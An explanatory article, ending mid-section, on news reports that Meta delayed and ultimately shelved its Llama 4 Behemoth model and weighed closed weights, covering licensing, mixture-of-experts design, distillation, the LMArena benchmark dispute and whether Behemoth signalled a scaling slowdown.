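# Reports that Meta delayed Llama 4 Behemoth and weighed abandoning open weights

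## What Behemoth was and what Meta had promised

Llama 4 Behemoth is a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, previewed it in April 2025 and never released it. It is known mainly from two newspaper reports. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the model because its own staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier ones. In July the New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new AI division had discussed dropping it and building a closed model instead. Many readers took the first report as a sign that making models bigger no longer made them much better, and the second as the end of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's policy of giving Meta's models away. Whether either reading is right depends largely on what kind of model Behemoth was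 and what Zuckerberg had committed Meta to.

### Llama and its licences

Behemoth belonged to Llama, a family of models that Meta began in February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the first version under a noncommercial licence, and researchers had to apply for access case by case. Meta said this was partly to prevent misuse. Within about a week, someone had put the files on BitTorrent, and Meta sent takedown requests that March.

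By July 2023, Meta had changed course. Anyone who accepted the licence for Llama 2 could download the model free of charge for research or business (Meta, 2023). Meta released Llama 3 on similar terms in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, that July.

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to input. A model has open weights if anyone can download them. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it on their own data, and Meta cannot see what they type into it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through an app or a paid interface. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed.

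Meta has called its releases since Llama 2 "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disputes the label. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity.

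The Llama licences do. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta is free to refuse. Fortune (2023) had found the same clause in the Llama 2 terms and read it as a way to lock out rivals. Anyone who distributes a product that contains Llama 4 must display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes a model trained on its output must put "Llama" at the front of that model's name. Companies and residents of the European Union get no rights to the multimodal models, the ones that take images as well as text, and that covers all of Llama 4. (They may still use other people's products with Llama inside.)

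Zuckerberg gave a commercial defence in April 2024, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) that Meta wanted a share of the revenue if a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold its model. That is an ordinary thing to want, but a model released on those terms isn't open source. Meta nearly concedes this in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, where it answers "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

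### The largest Llama 4 model

In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Llama 3 had been meant to make open source competitive with closed models, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (statement reproduced by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, 2025). On 5 April, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. The figures in the table come from Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

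| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

Some later accounts give Behemoth 128 experts, which is Maverick's number. The independent digest *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) has 16, like Meta.

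Each model has two parameter counts because all three are mixtures of experts. In an older, dense design such as Llama 3.1's, every parameter is used to process every token (a word or part of one). A mixture of experts splits some layers of the network into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. In Maverick, these layers alternate with dense ones. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token to one shared expert and to one of 128 others. Maverick uses only about 4% of its parameters on any one token. These active parameters roughly determine the amount of arithmetic per token, while memory use depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts.

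With 288 billion active parameters, Behemoth does less arithmetic per token than the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although it is nearly five times as large. It does about seventeen times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick. The main obstacle is storage. Scout's weights take more than 200 gigabytes, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*, or about two bytes per parameter. At that rate, Behemoth's weights would take nearly four terabytes, and holding them would require about fifty Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

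Zuckerberg returned to Patel's podcast after the launch and said that nobody would want to run a model like Behemoth in a consumer product, and that "the whole value" lay in distilling it into something smaller (*Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025).

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model guesses the next token in a text and is then adjusted to make the actual next token, called the hard target, more likely. A teacher adds a soft target, which is its probabilities for every possible next token. If a sentence breaks off at "She poured the", the hard target might be "tea". The soft target also shows that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "gravel" was not, so the student learns more from the same sentence.

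Meta trained Maverick on both, with a formula that shifted the balance between them as training went on. It did this during pretraining and called the method codistillation. Running a model of Behemoth's size over trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation, and this arrangement let Meta spread that computation across most of Maverick's training data. Meta credited codistillation with "substantial quality improvements" but gave no figure. Zuckerberg's rule of thumb was that a distilled model could keep 90 or 95% of the teacher's intelligence at a tenth of the size.

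Behemoth had already served much of its purpose by the day Meta announced it, so not publishing it would waste less than one might expect from its size.

### What Meta claimed for it

Meta's main claim was that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. The two it named were MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Further down the post, Meta also describes Behemoth as state of the art "for non-reasoning models" on mathematics, multilingual and image benchmarks. That qualifier is missing from the summary at the top of the post and from the statement by Ahmed Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, that Willison reproduced. Zuckerberg went further, calling Behemoth "already the highest-performing base model in the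 world" in remarks quoted by R&D World. Few listeners would have noticed that "base model" is also a qualifier. It means a model that has not yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length, in writing, before it answers. This takes more computation and time per question, but the model does much better on problems with many steps. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven days before Meta's announcement. Reasoning models had made some of their largest gains in mathematics and science, the subjects of Meta's headline comparison. That comparison named three rivals, none of them a dedicated reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained ahead of Behemoth on several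 fronts, according to Firstpost's *Mark Zuckerberg-led Meta unveils new Llama 4 AI models*. Meta's qualified claim was therefore that Behemoth led the non-reasoning models, which no longer held the top scores.

A strong ordinary model is still useful because developers make reasoning models by training ordinary ones further, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 from its earlier V3. Zuckerberg told Patel that a Llama 4 reasoning model would "come out at some point". He also argued that people who chat with an assistant would rather have a good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one. This is a reasonable defence of Scout and Maverick, but it does little to defend Behemoth, which was always going to be slower than they were.

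Outsiders could not check Meta's claims about Behemoth because they had no access to its weights or to an interface for querying it. A separate dispute over Maverick's leaderboard score soon damaged Meta's credibility on benchmarks. It is also unclear how unfinished the model was. Meta wrote that Behemoth was "still training", but in the same post it described post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, largely in the past tense. The team had discarded 95% of Behemoth's supervised examples, compared with about half for the smaller models, and had rebuilt its reinforcement learning software to handle the model's size. This suggests that Behemoth was well past the middle of its development.

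Behemoth's size also raised expectations because of scaling laws. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its parameters, training data and computation grow. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each further cut of, say, a tenth requires multiplying the computation by the same factor again, and a given cut in prediction error does not improve the model's answers by a fixed amount. Meta's recent results had been encouraging. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was still learning after about 15 trillion tokens, although his team had expected it to level off more. Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 chips, was a much larger step in scale. If it disappointed, people were bound to ask whether further scaling would still bring improvements.

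### The case for open weights, and the conditions

Meta set no release date for Behemoth, writing only that it was "not yet releasing" the model. Zuckerberg said in his launch video that the company's goal was to "build the world's leading AI, open source it, and make it universally accessible", VentureBeat reported. Some weeks later he told Patel that Behemoth was "coming up" and that Meta was working out how the average developer could use something so big. Meta had not quite promised to publish the weights, but these statements gave readers little reason to suspect it might keep them.

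Much of the expectation came from "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay Zuckerberg published in July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that overtook the proprietary versions of Unix. He argued that developers would be able to adapt a model to their needs, keep their data to themselves and avoid dependence on a single vendor. He said Meta would avoid dependence on a competitor's platform, and that giving models away would not undercut its revenue because it did not rely on selling access to them. He also called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), since it would widen access and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* (2025), recalls the essay as part of a press campaign to rally the industry around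 Llama. Siegler had warned during that campaign that Zuckerberg would look hypocritical if Meta ever had to shift its stance.

Zuckerberg explained the reasoning more clearly in an April 2024 interview, where Patel pushed back on it. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply, it would save billions. He pointed to Meta's earlier decision to publish its server and data centre designs, after which suppliers standardised on them and Meta's costs fell. He also said that Apple had repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features on the iPhone, and he did not want a few AI companies to have the same power over Meta.

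Zuckerberg worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a uniquely powerful AI than about powerful AI being widely available. He argued that open software gets safer because many people find the security holes and everyone gets the fix. Patel replied that biological weapons may not work like software, and that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training. Zuckerberg granted the point about safety training and, on biological weapons, admitted that he didn't know "that everything in the world is like that".

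He also complained that investors saw openness as a temporary phase before Meta went proprietary, much as Romans before Augustus saw peace as a short break between wars.

But in the same conversation, Zuckerberg left himself room to do what the investors expected. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told Patel. He said Meta would not release a model's weights if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that releasing them would be irresponsible. In January 2024, according to The Decoder's account of an interview with The Verge, he had also leaned towards open source as long as it made sense and was safe and responsible, but did not want to commit to it. He never set a threshold. When Patel suggested that Meta write down in advance which findings would rule out a release, as other laboratories had done, Zuckerberg called it a fair point but turned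 to everyday harms, such as fraud and violence, which he thought more pressing.

The other condition was financial, and it is more relevant to what happened in 2025. Patel asked whether Meta would give away an entirely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. He pointed out that Meta opens its infrastructure but keeps its products closed, and had never published the code for Instagram. His case for open weights therefore depended on the model being infrastructure. If the model itself became more of the product, he conceded, releasing it would be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. "From what I can see so far," he told Patel in April 2024, "it doesn't seem like we're in that zone."

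## What the two reports said and what was later confirmed

The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 May 2025, nearly six weeks after Meta previewed Behemoth, that the company had delayed the model's release (*Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). The New York Times reported on 14 July that Meta might drop the model. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

### The Journal's account of a delay

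According to the Journal, Meta had planned early in Behemoth's development to release it in April, in time for its first conference for AI developers. It then aimed for June, and by mid-May for "fall or later". These were all internal targets. Nusca (2025) pointed out in Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

The delay was due to the model's quality, which engineers were struggling to improve significantly. Staff questioned whether its gains over "prior versions" were large enough to justify a public release. The Journal did not give a test score or name the versions. Behemoth may still have been better than those versions, since a model can beat its predecessor and not be worth releasing, especially when it is so expensive to run.

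More seriously, engineers and researchers reportedly feared that Behemoth would not perform as well as Meta had publicly said it did. The Journal's sources said that "training challenges" had hampered the model. They also said that senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team, which the executives blamed for the lack of progress, and that Meta was considering significant management changes in its AI product group.

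All of this came from "people familiar with the matter", whose number and jobs the Journal did not give. A Meta spokesman declined to comment, and Reuters got no immediate response, according to Babu's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*. The Reuters and Fortune articles repeated the Journal's claims without adding sources, so they are not further evidence for those claims. The Journal also reported that Meta could still decide to release Behemoth sooner than expected, perhaps in a more limited version.

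### The Times's account of a discussion

Before the second report, Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a 30 June memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The division included the company's existing AI teams and a new lab for its next models. He put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer.

Two weeks later, the Times reporter Eli Tan wrote that "a small group of top members of the lab", including Wang, had "discussed abandoning" Behemoth "in favor of developing a closed model" during the previous week. Tan attributed this to two people with knowledge of the matter. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the passage, as does Bangkok Post's *Meta’s superintelligence lab weighs a major strategy shift* (2025), a reprint from 16 July.

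TechCrunch summarised the rest of the Times report in an article that BusinessGhana republished. Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because its internal results were underwhelming. Testing reportedly stopped when the new lab launched. Meta had made no decision about a closed model, and Zuckerberg would have to approve any change.

The Times reported some things that had already happened to Behemoth and one conversation about what might come next. That conversation combined two choices that Meta could make separately. Meta could drop Behemoth because it was weak and still publish the weights of its successor, or finish Behemoth and keep it closed.

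Quartz recalled an earlier Times report that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Superintelligence* (Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), which the research firm SemiAnalysis had published on 11 July, included a "post-mortem" on Behemoth. Siegler wrote that Kalley Huang of The Information had backed up the Times report. He also suggested that people inside Meta who wanted to keep its models open might be leaking to put pressure on the company. He was guessing, but people who talk to reporters about an undecided question often hope to influence the decision.

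This time a Meta spokesperson replied, saying "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said the company planned "to continue releasing leading open source models", had not released everything it had developed in the past, and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward".

Siegler called this statement "bullshit", arguing that a closed model from the new lab would be a massive change from the strategy in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. He is right about the strategy, but the statement was defensible. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he was not committed to releasing everything, and TechCrunch noted that Meta already used more advanced closed models in products such as its Meta AI assistant.

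Meta could have issued the same statement whatever it decided. The spokesperson did not comment on a possible move away from Behemoth, according to TechCrunch. The statement also did not settle whether Meta's best model would be open, because "leading open source models" could mean either Meta's best models or the best open models from any company.

### How a discussion became a decision

Within hours of the Times report, some readers were describing a discussion as a decision. On 14 July Kellogg (2025) posted on Bluesky that the new division "is scrapping Llama 4 & probably abandoning open source AI altogether". Directly underneath, he quoted the Times passage, in which a few people had "discussed abandoning" one model. His post also extended the claim from that model to the whole Llama 4 family, two members of which anyone could already download.

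The next day, Analytics India Magazine's headline, *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?*, presented the discussion as a plan. The article's text, which Climateer Investing (2025) copied that day under the same title, first said that Meta had "reportedly considered abandoning" the model but later described the company as "planning to abandon" it. Acharya (2025) made the same mistake in *Meta's new AI team considers scrapping open-source model*, written for the news app Inshorts. The headline was accurate, but the text said executives were "planning to scrap" Behemoth.

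Other outlets had also altered the May report, though in smaller ways. The Journal wrote that Meta had "internally slated" the model for April. A day later, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) described a delay from "its original April launch", which sounds like a date Meta had announced. Nusca correctly described the April date as internal, but wrote that Meta "may very well" release Behemoth earlier by limiting its capabilities. The Journal had said only that it could.

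Kellogg and the headline writers turned out to be right about Behemoth within about five weeks. But the Times's sources had not said this in July, and the Times had not reported their other claim, that Meta had given up on open models.

### The leaderboard dispute

The Journal's sources feared that Behemoth would fall short of Meta's claims. Nobody outside Meta could test this directly, but the company had already run into trouble over its claims about Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models it had released.

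On the weekend of the launch, Maverick took second place on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. On LMArena, a website also known as Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

The version of Maverick that ranked second on LMArena was a variant that Meta described as "optimized for conversationality", not the one people could download. That was likely to help it, because the site's users vote for the answers they like. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But LMArena said in a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customised. LMArena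 published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its policies and added the public version of Maverick to the site.

The public version did much worse, ranking below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. When Patel told Zuckerberg at the end of April that Maverick was in 35th place, Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He said that the released model had no such tuning and that many benchmarks were easy to game. He was confirming the tuning but disputing that it mattered much. He had a point about the benchmarks, but Meta had entered the tuned version itself.

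*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million LMArena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena had an unstated policy that let a few developers test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked.

This inflates scores even if nobody tunes anything. If the 27 variants are equally good and each rating contains some random error, the highest rating will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. A developer that publishes only that rating will seem to have a better model than it does. Testing 27 variants does not prove that Meta chose its entry this way. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from private testing. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models to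 the site.

Other testers had trouble reproducing the scores Meta published for Llama 4 on ordinary benchmarks. Some suspected that Meta had tested different models from the ones it released. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then in charge of generative AI at Meta, denied this and blamed differences in how cloud providers had set up the models, according to a summary of Fast Company's *Yann LeCun*.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, contradicted him. LeCun told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is the strongest statement on the subject from anyone who worked at Meta. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that LeCun had recently said he had had almost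 nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different technology, and he regards large language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

Fast Company's account of his remarks names Maverick and Scout, not Behemoth. Nobody has shown that Meta inflated Behemoth's scores, but Meta published them in the same announcement as the scores for the other two models. The Maverick dispute makes the staff fears that the Journal described easier to believe.

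### What became of Behemoth and its team

On 19 August 2025 the Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was developing a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Ten days later the Financial Times reported in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) that Meta was "no longer actively working on releasing" Behemoth to the public after it "failed to perform as hoped". The second report's wording is narrower, because Meta could stop preparing a model for release and still use it internally to train smaller ones, the purpose Zuckerberg had stressed in April.

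By the end of August, three newspapers had reported that Behemoth performed worse than Meta had hoped. Their sources were all anonymous and may have overlapped, so the reports are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

Meta gave the Financial Times a good deal of comment for that article. It explained the timing of one scientist's appointment and dismissed a claim that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed over deadlines as "manufactured tension without basis in fact". But the article contains no denial from Meta about Behemoth. This silence is somewhat informative, because a company willing to dispute a claim about its executives' deadlines would presumably also have liked to say that its largest model was fine.

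Meta never released Behemoth. The Journal's date, "fall or later", was so open-ended that it was almost impossible to prove wrong, but the model's weights were still unpublished in December 2026, a year after that fall. Meta came closest to conceding the underlying problem in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta had said its next models were meant to help it catch up with rivals after Llama 4 fell significantly behind. This is Axios' paraphrase, and it refers to the whole Llama 4 family, not Behemoth specifically.

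The claim about management changes has better evidence, because reporters saw the memos. Later in May 2025, chief product officer Chris Cox split Meta's generative AI work into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which kept the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported, citing his memo, that no executives were leaving. Al-Dahle became one of the two leaders of AGI Foundations. At that point, Meta had reorganized the Llama team without obviously punishing anyone.

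That lasted about three months. On 19 August Wang told staff in another memo that he was dividing Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups. He would lead TBD Lab, a small group in charge of the largest models, and he dissolved AGI Foundations. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) describes the memo, and Business Insider published it, although Meta did not answer when Goldman asked it to confirm the text (*Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, 2025). By The Information's count, cited in Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, this was Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months.

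The memo assigned the unit's staff to the product, infrastructure and research groups. Glover (2025) observed in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* that it did not mention TBD Lab as a destination for any of them. Al-Dahle moved to "strategic" projects under Wang and did not get a team of his own. Most of the people who had built Llama 4 were no longer building Meta's most advanced models.

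This fits the Journal's claim that executives blamed the team. LeCun later said much the same on the record, telling the Financial Times that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun linked this to the benchmark results, while the Journal's sources said the executives were angry about Behemoth. Both may be true, since largely the same people were responsible for the results and the model.

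Other details still depend on the original anonymous sources. The April and June targets come only from the Journal, although Meta previewed the model in April and then held its conference without releasing it. The staff's fear about Meta's public claims also comes from the Journal, and the halt in testing comes from the Times. Neither the Journal nor the Financial Times published any of the internal results that had disappointed Meta, so their readers could not tell how far Behemoth had fallen short or on which tasks.

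## Why Behemoth fell short and whether it showed a scaling slowdown

Other companies were also having trouble with large models in the spring of 2025. The Journal's report compared Behemoth's delay with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a machine learning researcher at New York University, told the newspaper that progress was small at all the labs. With three well-funded companies late at once, it was reasonable to wonder whether the cause was an obstacle they all faced rather than a problem specific to Meta.

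GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, seemed to confirm this. In an undated note titled *GPT 4.5*, the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks the model turned out "not very interesting" for that price. Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later described the two years before April 2026 as "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural20 (2026).

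People who say that scaling is slowing down may mean that extra computation no longer lowers a model's prediction error as much as the scaling laws predict, or that the error still falls as predicted but the improvement isn't worth the money. Lockwood's phrase suggests that the scaling laws stopped holding, but the prices he cites show only that a bigger model can be poor value. Behemoth could be evidence for either claim, but only if it was a big step up in scale.

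### How much of a scale-up Behemoth was

It probably wasn't, at least in computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. Running the model forward takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For Behemoth this gives

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

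The number of tokens is an assumption, because Meta did not say how much of the Llama 4 data mixture Behemoth processed. Meta put the size of the whole mixture, which included images and video, at "more than 30 trillion" tokens. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believed that Behemoth needed far more data than Llama 3. Their phrase "3-4x order of magnitude larger" is unclear, but they seem to mean three to four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens.

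| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Relative to Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Behemoth, using Meta's figure | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Behemoth, using SemiAnalysis's figure | 288 billion | 45–60 trillion | 7.8–10.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1–2.8 |

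Meta also reported that each of its 32,000 chips performed 390 trillion operations per second while training Behemoth. At that speed, training would take about 48 days under the lower estimate and 72 to 96 days under the higher ones. All of these are plausible for a large training run, so the chip figures don't show which token count is right.

By Meta's figure, Behemoth used about 40% more computation than Llama 3.1. Because the scaling laws are power laws, increases in computation are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 40% increase is only about 15% of a tenfold step, and even 2.8 times as much computation is less than half of one. Meta's previous jump, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, was more than fortyfold. Even if the scaling laws held perfectly, Behemoth's extra computation should have produced only a modest gain, which a flaw in the design or the data could easily have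 wiped out.

A proper test of scaling would multiply the computation while keeping the recipe fixed. Meta kept the computation fairly similar but replaced a dense design with a mixture of experts, trained on images and video alongside text from the start, and doubled the data.

A reasonable objection is that Meta expected more from Behemoth than a 40% increase implies, because it wrote that a mixture of experts gives better quality than a dense model for the same training computation. That makes the disappointment more surprising. But if the new design failed to deliver what Meta expected, the design seems a more likely cause than scaling.

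### What SemiAnalysis thinks went wrong

The most detailed diagnosis is a post-mortem that SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, published in July 2025. SemiAnalysis introduces it as its own view, with "we believe", and Meta has not confirmed it.

One alleged mistake was chunked attention. Attention is the part of a language model that draws on earlier tokens when processing a new one. In standard attention, each token can draw on every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Chunked attention divides the text into fixed blocks and lets a token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens needs about a sixteenth of the computation that standard attention would.

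The problem occurs at the boundaries between blocks. Token 8,000 can draw on the 7,999 tokens before it, but token 8,001 starts a new block and can draw on none of them. A sliding window, which other developers use, avoids this by always covering the most recent stretch of text. Behemoth also had some layers with access to the whole text, but SemiAnalysis did not think they were enough. The problem matters most for a reasoning model, whose reasoning can easily fill more than one block. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed it.

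Meta also chose an unusual way to assign tokens to experts. Under token-choice routing, the common method, the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the best K of them. Some experts then receive far more tokens than others, which leaves the unpopular ones undertrained. Expert-choice routing, which Google introduced in 2022, turns the selection around. The router scores every token for each expert and gives that expert the best N. With T tokens and E experts,

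N = K × T / E,

so every expert receives the same amount of work, and the chips holding the experts stay evenly busy.

This works less well when the model generates text. In SemiAnalysis's example, a training batch has 16 texts of about 8,000 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in all. With Behemoth's 16 experts, and K set to 1 as in Maverick, each expert gets 8,000 tokens. But a model writes its answers one token at a time, so if it is answering 16 people at once, each step has only 16 tokens and each expert gets one.

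The proportion is the same, but the selection is much worse. The router can find 8,000 tokens that suit a particular expert when it has 128,000 to choose from. When it has only 16, it assigns the expert exactly one, though there may be no suitable tokens or as many as three. During training, the router can also rank a token against later tokens from the same text, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text.

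Developers therefore usually finish training such a model with token-choice routing. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta switched partway through the run, which is not unusual, but performance dropped and Behemoth ended up "meaningfully worse" than a model that had used token choice throughout.

Meta also reportedly switched data mid-run, from public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, to pages from its own crawler. SemiAnalysis considers data from a company's own crawler generally better, but says the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because nobody had tried the process at that scale. It adds that Meta, unlike the other leading labs, did not use YouTube.

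In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used about a five-millionth of Behemoth's computation, and they suspect that data quality matters less for big models, which have capacity to spare. They also argue that design research has been valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible. If so, Behemoth's attention and routing choices may have hurt it more than its messy data did.

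SemiAnalysis's last complaint was about management. Before a big run, a developer can train two small models that differ in a single feature, compare them, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, since a feature that helps a small model may hurt a large one. SemiAnalysis says that Meta put some features into Behemoth without testing them properly in this way, while researchers pursued different directions and nobody in charge chose between them. Meta's announcement does describe MetaP, a technique for choosing settings, such as learning rates, that carry over from one model size to another, but choosing good settings for a model with chunked attention doesn't establish whether the model should use it.

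The diagnosis is plausible and fits the "training challenges" that the Journal's sources described. But SemiAnalysis wrote it after the model was in trouble and did not estimate how much damage each mistake did. Successful runs have embarrassing problems too. While training GPT-4.5, which it went on to release, OpenAI saw promising signs that the model was generalising to unfamiliar code, then realised that parts of the private test code were copies of public code that the model had memorised, according to SemiAnalysis's own account.

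### What happened at other companies

The other two delays in the Journal's comparison did not last long. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, but it released Claude Opus 4 a week after the article appeared. OpenAI released GPT‑5 on 7 August, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence".

Companies make such claims at every launch, but outside measurements also showed progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In a forum comment, the user tdko gives time horizons of 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4, 92 for OpenAI's o3 and 137 for GPT-5. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored three points higher than o3, which was less than four months older. Seven months later, GPT-5.4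 Pro scored another eight and a half points higher.

Epoch AI found that the best score on that index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out the irony that this began just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. A separate Epoch AI analysis found the acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on coding tasks, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

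So Shwartz-Ziv's remark proved a poor description of AI in general. But faster progress does not show that pretraining was working well, because reasoning models arrived in the same period and labs made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, the usual measure of prediction error, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

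The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the labs sped up at different times. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic reached later.

This explains part of Behemoth's problem. Meta had used reinforcement learning on Behemoth but still presented it as a non-reasoning model, so it would have looked weak beside o3 even if its training had gone perfectly. But that doesn't explain why Meta's own staff saw too little improvement over "prior versions". The state of pretraining matters more to that question.

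### Whether pretraining had stalled

The best evidence on pretraining is Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which published OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, a score of 0.91 means a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 means 47%.

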